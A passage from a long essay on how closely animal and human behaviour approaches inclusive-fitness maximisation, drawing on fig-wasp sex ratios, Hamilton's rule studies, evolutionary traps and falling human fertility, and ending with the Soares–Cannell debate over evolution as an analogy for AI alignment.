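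Drives whose targets must be learned are a good test of this argument. People favour their siblings and usually find the idea of sex with them repellent, but nobody is born knowing who their siblings are. Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reported in 2007 that both attitudes depend on cues, such as how long two children lived together and whether the older one saw their mother caring for the younger as a baby. These cues can mislead. Joseph Shepher found that unrelated Israelis who grew up in the same kibbutz peer group almost never married each other.

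So genes don't seem to have to encode the concept of a sibling, because they can build a procedure that picks out particular people by how the child met them. Symons suggested something similar for beauty, that people unconsciously average the faces they see and use the result as a standard of attractiveness. If he is right, people learn the standard through an inherited procedure.

Status is a harder case, because societies award it for such different things, including owning cattle, fighting and publishing papers. Genes could still make people enjoy certain reactions from others, such as attention and deference, and leave them to learn what produces those reactions. But recognising deference takes much more interpretation than tasting sugar. If selection built a drive for deference, Turner and Pope's argument can't rule out every drive towards something abstract.

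Because concepts are inaccessible to genes, a gene that attaches desire directly to the concept of inclusive fitness is unlikely. A desire for many surviving children would be easier to build, since babies cry, have recognisable faces and stay near their parents for years. Selection could have used those cues to make people want more children in the way that they want more food. If people lack such a desire, or have only a weak one, the inaccessibility of concepts is probably not the whole explanation.

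### When a desire for fitness would pay

A desire for descendants spreads only if it changes what people do. Suppose that, without contraception, people who enjoy sex and love the babies that result raise four children each, whether or not they also want descendants. Selection then does not favour the desire. If contraception arrives and people with the desire raise three children while the others raise two, the desire has a large advantage, provided that children inherit it.

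A forager who wants food can use all her intelligence to find it, so separate drives don't have to work as rigid reflexes. Wanting descendants helps her only when food, or something else she wants, has stopped leading to them and she can tell that it has. For selection to favour this desire, such cases must be common enough to outweigh any disadvantage of the extra deliberation, and must keep occurring for many generations. If the mismatch were always the same, selection could adjust the old drive instead.

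Her judgement also has to be better than the drive it overrules. If her drives lead her to the better option 90 per cent of the time and her reasoning about descendants does so 80 per cent of the time, always following her reasoning would lower her fitness. If a change in the environment reduces the drives' success to 60 per cent, following her reasoning would raise her fitness. Selection has only recently acted on people who understand reproduction this well.

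Even then, selection might favour something simpler than a desire for inclusive fitness. Suppose a woman can either raise one more child or, with the same effort, help her full sister raise three more. By Hamilton's rule she should help her sister, since 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1. If she wanted only to have as many children of her own as possible, she would make the wrong choice. But if she cared half as much about each niece or nephew as about a child of her own, she would make the right one without having heard of inclusive fitness.

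## How close does animal behaviour come to the fitness optimum?

An animal's drives and rules of thumb may lead it close to the choice that would maximise its fitness, or far from it. To measure how far, biologists need a behaviour for which theory predicts a number. The best-studied example is the share of sons among a mother's offspring.

In most species, about half of a mother's offspring should be sons. If sons are scarce, each son has more offspring on average than each daughter, so mothers who produce more sons have more grandchildren until the scarcity ends. In 1967 Hamilton pointed out that this reasoning assumes that sons compete for mates with males from the whole population. In some insects, brothers compete mainly with each other, which he called local mate competition.

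In fig wasps, for example, one or a few females, called foundresses, squeeze into a fig through a tiny opening, often losing their wings on the way (Greeff and Kjellberg 2022, *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*). They pollinate the flowers inside and lay eggs in some of them. When the next generation matures, the males mate with the females inside the fig and chew a hole through its wall, and the mated females fly off to find other figs.

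A lone foundress who lays 50 sons and 50 daughters sends out 50 mated daughters. If she lays 10 sons and 90 daughters, she sends out 90, as long as ten sons can mate with them all and cut the exit. Any more sons would only compete with their brothers for matings.

### The predicted share of sons

With several foundresses in a fig, a son can also mate with other mothers' daughters, which makes sons more valuable. Suppose that n foundresses lay equal numbers of eggs and that mating within the fig is random. One foundress has a share x of sons, and the others have a share s. Her fitness is proportional to

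w = (1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)] / [x + (n − 1)s]

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the females her sons mate with, which is her share of sons multiplied by the number of females per male in the fig. If a son mates with one of her own daughters, the pair counts twice, because their young inherit her genes from both parents.

We want the share that no mother can improve on by changing alone. Setting the derivative of w with respect to x to zero, and then setting x equal to s, gives

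−1 + (1 − s)/s − 1/(ns) = 0

Each extra son costs her one daughter (the −1) and gains the matings of an average male, (1 − s)/s. He also leaves more males competing for fewer females, which costs her sons 1/(ns) matings between them. The solution is

s = (n − 1)/2n

For two foundresses, the optimal proportion of sons is one quarter. If each lays 100 eggs and both have 25 sons, each scores 150, from 75 daughters and 75 females mated by her sons. If one switched to 50 sons while the other kept 25, she would score about 133. If she switched to 10, she would score about 137.

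| Foundresses | Sons, diploid species | Sons, wasps with inbreeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 37.9% |
| 10 | 45% | 43.8% |

The zeros mean that a lone foundress should have as few sons as will do the job.

The last column is lower because of wasp genetics. As in ants and bees, unfertilised eggs become males, so a mother can control the sex of an egg by fertilising it or not. Inbreeding makes her more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which favours having more daughters. Biologists therefore multiply the diploid prediction by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F runs from 0 for no inbreeding to 1 for complete inbreeding. If every fig has two foundresses, F is 0.2 and the prediction falls from 25 to 21.4 per cent. In nature the number of foundresses varies from fig to fig, and a foundress is unlikely to know how inbred her population currently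 is, so Greeff and Kjellberg expect selection to adapt her behaviour to the average level of inbreeding.

### What the wasps do

Researchers can count the dead foundresses in a fig, or put a chosen number of wasps into figs covered with mesh bags. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* (2009) reports that sons typically make up 10 per cent of offspring with one foundress, 25 per cent with two and 40 per cent with four, and that the share levels off at around half.

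Greeff and Kjellberg compared 36 data sets on 25 species with predictions that allow for inbreeding. The share of sons fell in only two of 33 data sets when the number of foundresses rose from one to two. On average, the share of sons was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two foundresses and 4.3 points below with three.

Greeff and Kjellberg think the many biologists who have treated this result as a triumph for the theory have exaggerated the fit. The errors are mostly in the same direction, towards too many daughters. The biologist Steven Orzack pointed out that averages can also hide individual mistakes, because one mother's excess of sons can offset another's shortage.

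A very simple rule could also produce much of the fit. Foundresses usually lay mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. A foundress who always laid ten sons before any daughters would have 10 per cent sons if she laid 100 eggs alone, 20 per cent if interference from a rival limited her to 50 eggs, and 40 per cent if three rivals limited her to 25. Her share of sons would rise roughly as the theory predicts, even though she had not responded to her rivals. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (2015) reports experiments in Xishuangbanna, China, in which interference between foundresses, not a change in what mothers were trying to lay, accounted for the rising share.

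Some fig wasps do respond to the presence of other foundresses. In two species, experimenters put several foundresses in a fig but sterilised all except one, by irradiating them or cutting off their egg-laying organs. The fertile foundress had more sons than she would have had alone. However, the response depends on fairly crude cues. In one of these species, the first foundress responds to a second who arrives within half an hour but not to one who arrives four hours later. Foundresses of another species respond even when their companions belong to a different species, whose sons do not compete with theirs.

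Greeff and Kjellberg's calculations suggest why selection might have produced a strong bias towards daughters but only a rough adjustment to the presence of other foundresses. In a population where everyone else has half sons, a lone foundress who cuts her proportion of sons to 10 per cent raises her fitness by 80 per cent. Once everyone has mostly daughters, fine adjustments matter much less. If two foundresses lay 210 eggs each, the best number of sons for each is 45, but anything from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9 per cent of the best possible fitness. In a large population, selection can act on differences that small if the best number stays constant, but it changes whenever the other foundress lays a few more eggs or has a few more sons.

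Missing information limits precision too. *Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. The males can't fly, so they mate where they hatch. Females produce a larger share of sons when other females are laying nearby, as the theory predicts. *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (Shuker and West, 2004) found that females respond mainly to eggs that other females have laid, and less to the other females themselves. *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps* (Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues) found that in the wild, a female's share of sons on a pupa depended on the proportion of eggs there that were hers. The number of females laying on the whole patch had no direct effect.

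A female who has mated with her brother should have even more daughters than one who has mated with a stranger, because her daughters are more closely related to her. Shuker (2004) looked for this difference with five females on each patch, which should make it easier to detect, but didn't find it. The females probably can't tell a brother from a stranger. A female can also be physically unable to produce enough daughters. *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022) shows that a female short of sperm has too many sons because she can't fertilise enough eggs, and only fertilised eggs become daughters.

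### Turkeys and long-tailed tits

Field tests of Hamilton's rule are harder, because researchers have to estimate how many offspring a helper would have had without helping. In *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys*, Krakauer (2005) studied males that court females in pairs, although only the dominant male fathers chicks. According to Indiana Public Media's *turkeys as wingmen*, males that courted alone averaged less than one offspring during the study, while dominant males in pairs averaged about seven.

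If lone males show what each partner would have achieved by himself, the subordinate gives up less than one chick and his partner gains about six. Helping then raises the subordinate's inclusive fitness if their relatedness is above one sixth. Genetic tests put it at about 0.42, not far below that of full brothers. Weighted by relatedness, the partner's gain is worth about 2.5 chicks to the subordinate, which is more than he loses. Dominant males might be more attractive than loners even without a helper, which would make the helper's contribution smaller. But it would have to fall from six chicks to about 2.4 before helping stopped raising his inclusive fitness.

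*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) estimates the fitness that birds lose by helping, which is harder to estimate. Predators destroy most of these small birds' nests, and late in the season some birds that have lost their own broods help feed another pair's chicks. Researchers have followed about 100 breeding adults a year near Sheffield since 1994. They count young males that survive to breed locally, because most young females leave the area.

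Each additional helper raises a male fledgling's chance of surviving to breed by 6.2 percentage points. An average brood has 8.9 fledglings, 53 per cent of them male, so a helper adds

8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062 ≈ 0.292 young males

The average relatedness between helpers and broods is only 0.16, which reduces this benefit to 0.0467. Helpers also reduce the father's workload, which improves his chance of surviving to breed again and brings the total benefit to 0.0479.

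On the other side, Hatchwell and colleagues estimate that helping lowers the helper's own chance of surviving to the next year by 23 percentage points. A male can expect to produce 0.26 surviving sons in a year, and his relatedness to the young in his nest is about 0.48, since a few have other fathers. The cost is therefore

0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48 ≈ 0.0287

so the benefit exceeds it by about two thirds.

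The 23-point figure is an inference, and the raw data seem to contradict it. Among birds that had a relative to help, 56 per cent of those that helped survived, compared with 24 per cent of those that didn't. Hatchwell and colleagues think the 42 per cent that didn't help were in poor condition. Birds with no relative to help also had a survival rate of 56 per cent. If 42 per cent of them were in equally poor condition and survived at the same 24 per cent rate, the rest must have survived at a rate of about 79 per cent, which is 23 points higher than the helpers' rate.

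That assumption could easily be wrong without changing the conclusion, because the loss in survival would have to exceed 38 points to outweigh the benefit. The estimate of the benefit is a greater concern, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of extra young males runs from 0.11 to 0.53. At the lower end, the total benefit would be about 0.019, which is less than the estimated loss.

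Even if the rule holds on average, that only shows that helping is better than not helping. Many helpers feed unrelated chicks, and Hatchwell and colleagues find that they gain nothing by it. A bird that helped only relatives would do better, so the tits are some way from the optimum.

Studies like this are uncommon. Hatchwell and colleagues count 12 in Bourke's 2014 review, *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, and only three are of vertebrates. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) objects that they don't test the rule, because researchers usually start with an existing behaviour that selection has presumably favoured. Finding that the behaviour increases inclusive fitness is then not very surprising. We can still use the estimates to judge whether benefits to relatives are large enough to explain the helping, but not whether help would be absent where rb is less than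 c.

Experimenters can test Hamilton's rule if they set the costs, benefits and relatedness themselves. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) did so with evolving robots. The rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve, even though the robots' genes interacted in ways that its usual derivation excludes. However, robots are very different from animals such as turkeys.

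Comparing species also lets us make a prediction that could fail. The choice of whom to help matters more when help makes more difference to the young, so helpers should be choosier in species where it does. Ashleigh Griffin and Stuart West tested this in 2003 by combining studies of birds and mammals that breed cooperatively. Helpers generally favoured closer kin, and did so more strongly in species where helping brought greater benefits. This is better evidence for kin selection than finding another species in which helping increases the helper's inclusive fitness, but it shows only the direction of a trend, not how close any animal comes to its best choice.

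### Beer bottles, roads and cuckoos

Some animals make choices that are far from the best available. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps on the glass, much like a female's wing cases but far larger. The males kept trying despite having no success, and Gwynne and Rentz saw ants attacking one of them on a bottle.

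Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a once reliable cue now leads an animal to a choice that lowers its fitness. Before there were bottles, a male that approached anything large, brown and bumpy would have found a female. The bottle is also an exaggerated version of the cue. Tinbergen and his colleagues found that birds tried to sit on giant artificial eggs in preference to their own. No real egg in the nest was ever enormous, so a preference for bigger eggs would have led the birds' ancestors to much the same choices as a preference for eggs of the right size, and there was little selection for an upper limit.

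Mayflies fall into a similar trap on roads. They find water to lay their eggs in by looking for horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies in Hungary were laying on dry asphalt, where the eggs die. Shiny black plastic sheets also attracted the mayflies, while aluminium foil, which is brighter but polarises light differently, did not. Asphalt can polarise light more strongly than a stream does, so a mayfly may prefer the road even when there is water beside it. Adult mayflies live for a few days at most and never see what happens to their eggs, so they cannot learn from the mistake.

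A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick several times her own size looks like the clearest failure to maximise fitness. She normally uses the gaping mouths in the nest and the rate of begging calls to judge how much food to bring. The cuckoo has only one mouth, but it calls like a whole brood. Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested this in the 1990s by putting a single blackbird chick, about as big as a cuckoo, in reed warblers' nests. The warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, but they brought as much when the researchers played cuckoo calls beside the nest.

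Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that a warbler could be worse off if she learned what her own chicks look like and rejected any others. A young cuckoo throws the host's eggs out of the nest, so a warbler who got a cuckoo in her first brood would see only the cuckoo. She would learn that her chicks look like cuckoos, and would then reject her own in later broods.

A made-up example shows how much that could reduce a host's breeding success. Suppose she has three broods in her life, each with a one in five chance of getting a cuckoo, and raises four chicks from each brood without one. If she feeds whatever is in the nest, she raises 9.6 chicks on average. Now suppose she learns from her first brood, and rejecting a later cuckoo gives her time to raise two chicks in a new nest. She then raises an average of 11.2 chicks if her first brood is her own and none if it isn't, for an overall average of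 just under nine.

A warbler that feeds a cuckoo may be following the best rule available to a bird with her information, even though the result in that nest is disastrous. For insects that lay eggs on asphalt, by contrast, a simple improvement, such as also checking for wetness, would seem to help. Cuckoos also evolve along with their hosts, so selection on cuckoos keeps undermining the cues that hosts have evolved to use, whereas roads and bottles are new, and selection has had little time to change how insects respond to them.

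Together with the wasps, these cases suggest that behaviour comes closest to the optimum when a mistake greatly reduces fitness, the situation is common, and the animal can detect a cue that reliably indicates the best choice. Across birds and wasps, how well parents can predict the conditions their offspring will meet helps explain how well their sex ratios fit the theory. The same mechanism can be precise in one place and useless in another. For example, a mayfly's eye presumably works as well over a road as over a river, but the cue it uses to find water is misleading over the road.

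We can't use evolutionary traps to estimate how often animals behave maladaptively. People write papers about striking cases, such as beetles trying to mate with beer bottles, but nobody publishes a count of the beetles that ignored the bottles.

### Can biologists make any result fit?

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists replace it with another and never consider that the trait might not be an adaptation. If biologists can always make an optimality model fit by adding a constraint or a hidden benefit, the model's success is very weak evidence that the behaviour is close to optimal.

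Research on sex ratios partly supports this complaint. Greeff and Kjellberg list eleven possible explanations for fig wasps having too many daughters and dismiss only four as unlikely. The theory is also vague about lone foundresses. The formula gives them zero sons, which can't be right, so biologists say a lone foundress should have "just enough". Sons make up about 12 per cent of the brood on average across 39 species, but closer to 4 per cent in very large broods. Either figure could be "just enough" if nobody specifies the number in advance.

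In one fig wasp species, a single male cut an exit from the fig 63 per cent of the time, and four males did so 89 per cent of the time. If biologists had similar data on how many females a male can mate with, they could predict the number of sons before counting them.

Researchers can check most of the proposed explanations for the surplus of daughters in the same way. One is that sons are more likely to die as larvae. In one species, about 23 per cent of male larvae died, compared with less than 7 per cent of females. If a mother lays 25 sons and 75 daughters, about 19 sons and 70 daughters survive at those rates, and the share of sons drops from 25 to under 22 per cent. This drop is larger than the average discrepancy for two foundresses. But in a related species, more females seem to die than males, so accounting for these deaths would make the fit worse there.

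Adding an assumption to the theory doesn't always make its predictions match the data either. In *Sclerodermus* wasps, groups of foundresses have far more daughters than the standard theory predicts. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, extend the theory to groups in which a few females produce most of the sons, as observations suggest happens in these wasps. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (2021) adds cooperation between females to explain a similar surplus of daughters in *Melittobia*, but reports that the wasps still have more daughters than its models predict.

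Biologists sometimes fit a model to results they already have. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, worked out how a mother should adjust her sex allocation when she shares a patch with sisters, after other researchers had found that some wasps do adjust theirs. The model's agreement with the data is therefore only weak support for it, and a better test would be to check its predictions in species not yet examined.

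Several of these models have failed. As with Shuker's wasps, though, a failure is usually evidence against a particular account of what the animal gains, loses or can detect, not against the general idea that selection has optimised the behaviour.

A successful model supports only the account it tests. Biologists study sex ratios in fig wasps partly because the wasps' way of life closely matches the assumptions of a simple model. Even so, Greeff and Kjellberg found no species that fitted both the model's assumptions and its predictions. A close match between model and behaviour in wasps gives us little reason to expect one in an animal whose options nobody can list.

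## Do people try to maximise their reproductive success, and do they succeed?

Researchers can't list all of a person's options, but they can count the person's children, and sometimes grandchildren and great-grandchildren. In small-scale societies, these counts somewhat support the idea that people behave as if they were maximising fitness, but in rich countries most of them are evidence against it.

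### Status and surviving children

William Irons proposed that people strive for whatever their society counts as success. He tested the idea among the Yomut Turkmen of northern Iran and found that richer men had more surviving children. On Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 inhabitants, Turke and Betzig (1985) concluded from observation and interviews that people valued wealth and status and sought them whenever possible. If wealth and status lead to children, people who pursue them will look like fitness-maximisers even if they never think about descendants.

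Men with higher status tend to have greater reproductive success in many societies, but the link is weak. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combines 288 results from 46 studies and reports an overall correlation of 0.19. Status here means strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success includes numbers of wives, births and surviving children. If men in a village averaged five surviving children, with a standard deviation of three, this correlation would mean that men whose status was one standard deviation above average had about 0.6 more surviving children than the average man.

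The equivalent figure for other male primates is 0.80, although it relates rank to mating success and doesn't account for whether the young survive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also tested whether status matters less among foragers, who often share food and resist anyone who tries to dominate them. It didn't seem to. The figure was 0.18 for both foragers and farmers with ploughs or similar technology, and 0.29 for herders, though the herders' figure is based on only 15 results. So a desire for status could have helped men reproduce long before there were kings with harems.

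Men with higher status mostly had more mates and more births, but there was less evidence that their children survived better. The Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, are a partial exception. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that men who could win fights and men respected for their skill or character both had more children within marriage and more affairs. The respected men also lost fewer children and married women who had started having children earlier.

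Correlations like these can mislead, since good health could make a man both a better hunter and more fertile. They also don't show that high-status men had as many descendants as they could have had.

### The fall in births

Fertility began to fall in France at the start of the nineteenth century, and in most of the rest of Europe, North America and Australasia between 1880 and 1920 (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002, *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*). Much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985. The world average has fallen from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. UN Geneva (2024) reports that more than half of all countries average fewer than 2.1, roughly the number at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself.

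Global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, according to a 2026 paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick described in IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put the global replacement rate close to 2.20 children per woman, because more children die in poor countries. The UN's central projection is that fertility will fall below replacement in about two decades. The estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, and *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports the economists' warning that the error in the data may be larger.

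South Korea is the extreme case. Its fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and recovered to 0.80 in 2025 (The Straits Times, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*). Births have since kept rising, with August 2026 the 26th monthly increase in a row (The Korea Herald, *Births up 13% in Aug. to highest in 7 years*, 2026). But at a rate of 0.80, 100 women have 80 children, about 39 of them daughters, and those daughters have about 31 children. In a 2024 government survey, South Koreans said they would ideally have 1.89 children on average, which is more than they have but far fewer than they could raise.

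In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), subtitled "The central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", Daniel Vining found that people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children in modern urban societies. This conflicted with sociobiologists' assumption that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their share of the next generation's genes. It was harder to explain than low fertility among the poor, which might reflect a lack of resources. The relationship was positive only for people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and sociobiologists cited these people most often.

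Vining's pattern is not universal. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention several studies of industrial societies in which richer men have slightly more children, mainly because poorer men are more likely to be childless. This weakens the claim that success reduces fertility, but it doesn't show that rich men maximise their reproductive success, since a rich man with two children could usually afford six.

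### Could fewer children mean more descendants?

A bird that lays too many eggs may raise fewer chicks than one that lays a moderate number, because it can't feed them all. Perhaps people with small families are making the same trade-off over a longer period, by providing for their children well enough that those children go on to have more children of their own.

Large families had drawbacks for parents in the past. Penn and Smith (2006), in *Differential fitness costs of reproduction between the sexes*, examined 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895. Parents with more children tended to die sooner, and this pattern was stronger among mothers than fathers.

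The benefit of a small family has to be large to make up for having fewer children. If one couple has two children and another has four, the first couple will have more grandchildren only if their children have, on average, more than twice as many children as the other couple's.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men with a moderate number of children had the most grandchildren. They found no sign of this. Men from smaller families had more education and higher incomes, but they did not have enough additional children to make up for having fewer siblings. As a result, the men with the most children also tended to have the most grandchildren.

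Stopping the count at grandchildren might still be too early, since inherited advantages could accumulate over more generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) looked further in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used official registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009. They also knew the size of the family each person grew up in.

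Small families brought social success. People from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, and were less likely to go to university. Most of these effects persisted, though more weakly, in their children and grandchildren. The educational benefit of a small family was greatest when the parents had high status.

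To compare long-term reproductive success, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and weighted that number by relatedness. Suppose a woman from the cohort has a grandson who can expect one more child and a newborn great-granddaughter who can expect 1.9. Her score is

(0.25 × 1) + (0.125 × 1.9) ≈ 0.49

This score rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children people had, without levelling off even among the largest families. The average person in the cohort had 1.7 children, far fewer than the number that would have given the highest score.

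The evidence against the rescue is strong for twentieth-century Sweden, but it comes from comparing families that differed in other ways. Couples who had six children may have been healthier than couples who had two, so we can't infer exactly how a sixth child would have affected any particular couple. The study also covers a period without famine or war in Sweden. Wealth might protect a family line in a catastrophe, and rare bad years can matter more than the average suggests, as the annual plants example showed.

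But the catastrophe would have to be severe. If a wealthy line stays the same size while a poorer one grows by half in each generation, the poorer line is five times as large after four generations. A disaster would then have to kill four fifths of the poorer line and none of the wealthy one to make them equal.

Having children earlier helps a family line to spread in a growing population, but makes it shrink faster when each generation is smaller than the last. In the Swedish data, people from lower-status families became parents sooner, so their descendants fitted more generations into the same period. If each generation is 80 per cent as large as the last, a line with four generations in a century shrinks to 41 per cent of its original size, while a line with three shrinks to 51 per cent.

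### Why people have small families

Contraception is the obvious explanation, because it lets people satisfy a desire for sex without the births that made the desire useful.

Contraception helps explain how people can have few children, but it is less helpful in explaining why they choose to. French fertility was falling more than a century before the contraceptive pill, when couples relied on methods such as withdrawal and abstinence. These methods take effort, so the couples who used them must have had some reason to want fewer children. Modern contraception mostly makes it easier to act on such reasons, and it also prevents many unintended births.

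Kaplan and colleagues think people in modern economies have fewer children because of competition for skills and income. Among hunter-gatherers, most wealth was food. Eating more affected a woman's hormones so that she could conceive again sooner, which led to more children whether or not she wanted them. Money and land do not affect ovulation in this way. Parents still have an evolved tendency to invest in their children's abilities when the returns are high. In modern economies, education brings high returns and takes many years, so parents keep investing in each child and have fewer children.

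The Swedish results fit this account well. Small families gained social success but had fewer descendants, and high-status families had the most to gain socially. This suggests that parents pursue a goal that used to accompany reproductive success but no longer does. The results don't prove that parents limited their families to gain social success. Kaplan and colleagues also say that their own American data are not a definitive test, partly because they ran some of the analyses before forming their hypotheses.

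Their account also helps explain why people have fewer children than they want. Longer education and a more careful search for a partner delay the first birth, and fertility declines with age. In South Korea, mothers are on average 33.2 years old when they have their first child (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). The recent rise in births followed a jump in marriages, as we would expect if many people had been postponing families they wanted.

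People also learn from others how many children to have. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson suggested in 1985 that people imitate those with prestigious jobs, who often got them by studying longer and postponing children. Someone who copies a successful teacher may copy her family size too, even if it contributed nothing to her success. Ron Lesthaeghe's work on Belgium supports a role for culture, since fertility fell earlier in French-speaking areas than in nearby Flemish-speaking ones, even where economic conditions were similar.

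Cultural transmission explains how small families spread to people who gain little from them, but not why the first people to limit their families did so. Competition for status explains that better. Neither explanation requires people to want to maximise their fitness. In both, people pursue things that their ancestors could pursue without having fewer descendants.

### Is selection now favouring a desire for children?

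Selection has had only a few generations to respond. If the desire for a large family is partly genetic, it should now be getting more common. Selection could also favour greater pleasure in babies, a dislike of contraception or anything else that leads to more births.

Goodman and colleagues report that one of the most consistent findings about present-day selection is that people who become parents earlier have more children over their lives. This holds in both traditional and modern populations. But a difference in family size changes the next generation's genes only if it is heritable, and the Swedish study had no genetic data.

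Comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary, provides some evidence of genetic influence. Joseph Rodgers and colleagues studied Danish twins born in the 1950s and reported in 2001 that genetic differences had a moderate influence on how many children people had and a stronger influence on the age at which they first tried to have one. That age reflects the desire for children more closely than the number of births does, although people may start trying early because they met a partner early.

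In 2015, Felix Tropf and colleagues studied the DNA of 6,758 women from Britain and the Netherlands. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in number of children and 15 per cent of the variation in age at first birth. Variants associated with an earlier first birth also tended to go with more children.

A rough calculation shows how quickly selection might work. Suppose that people have two children on average, with a variance of two. Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child grows up in a family of three. If 10 per cent of that difference is heritable, and nothing else changes, the next generation will average

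2 + 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 2.1 children

An increase of 0.1 children per generation is fast by evolutionary standards, but the world average has fallen by about one child since 1990, ten times as much in roughly one generation. Social change can easily hide or reverse the effects of selection.

The Swedish study also gives a reason to doubt that people from large families reliably have large families themselves. People who grew up with six or more siblings had only 0.05 of a standard deviation more children than people with at most one sibling, a difference that could be due to chance. If their parents passed on a desire for many children, through genes or upbringing, it had little effect on how many children that generation had. Such a desire could have more effect where contraception is universal and people are freer to act on their wishes.

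We also don't know what the relevant genes do. They might strengthen the wish for children, or they might affect fecundity, caution or how long people stay in education, and the last of these matters for the relationship between intelligence and fertility. Selection is probably favouring some traits that lead to more children in modern conditions, but the evidence that a desire for children is one of them is suggestive at best.

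### What people want and how many there are

Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that people don't aim at inclusive fitness, since they would refuse offers that a fitness-maximiser would accept. For example, someone might offer to replace a man's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at leading him to food and safety, or to kill him and use his atoms to build something that did nothing except spread his genes. Soares expects people to find such offers unattractive or horrifying. He also thinks that parents would still love their children if the children somehow no longer had genomes.

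The offer of death is not a very good test by itself, because a man who wanted descendants above almost everything else might still be too afraid to accept. His refusal does show that fitness is not his only aim, which is enough to support Soares's claim that people trade it off against other things.

Sperm donation is a more realistic test. A man who raises two children can have ten more through a clinic with little effort or expense, and those ten are as closely related to him as the two at home. Yet clinics often pay donors, whereas if men mainly wanted genetic descendants, they would be queuing to pay the clinics. Some men do donate far more, and in 2023 a Dutch court ordered one who had fathered at least 550 children to stop, but his case made the news because it was so unusual.

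Few men donate to sperm banks, probably because sperm banks are too new for evolved drives to respond to them. This explanation supports Soares's conclusion, even though a behavioural ecologist could offer it as a reply to him. Men know that donating would give them more genetic children, but most of them don't find this a strong reason to do it. Many people want instead to raise a small number of children whom they know and love.

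Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that we should judge evolution's success by how much humans have multiplied, not by whether individuals think about fitness or use condoms. He regards those as details of how evolution produced a highly intelligent and very numerous animal. There are about eight billion people, and Cannell puts human success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He adds that we don't find the ruins of earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce, though he admits that we could only be here to look if our own ancestors had avoided that fate.

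One critic replied that selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, so population size is the wrong measure. A commenter objected that, on this view, a gene could succeed completely by taking over a population while reducing it from a million to ten. But selection within a species can work this way, as in the earlier example where a selfish trait took over although it reduced everyone's number of offspring. If everyone had twice as many children, the population would double, but no gene would necessarily become more common relative to its alternatives.

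Cannell answered that the choice of measure doesn't affect his larger point, because humans are a success by any reasonable one. Even if they are, their success is little evidence of what people want. One commenter suggested measuring success by a species' total body mass and noted that cattle then do even better than humans. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, so their numbers aren't evidence that cows aim to have as many descendants as possible.

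Cannell's best evidence about individuals is that some people have consciously tried to continue their family lines. He mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and the biblical instruction to be fruitful and multiply. He predicts that the genes behind such motives would spread if other drives stopped producing enough children. This is plausible, but a nobleman who wanted an heir did not necessarily want as many descendants as possible. The genes would also spread slowly if the calculation above is even roughly right.

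Soares's argument is about what individuals aim at, and Cannell's is mainly about what the population has achieved, so both can be right. The human population grew so large in the past two centuries because death rates fell before birth rates did. People built sewers and developed vaccines largely because they didn't want to fall ill or lose their children, and those motives were enough to produce billions of descendants without anyone aiming at that number. A population can shrink even when most of its members want children, as has been happening in South Korea.

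## Does greater intelligence bring an agent closer to fitness?

People needed intelligence to develop vaccines, but also to develop the contraceptive pill. More intelligence could therefore move an agent towards the behaviour that would maximise its fitness or away from it.

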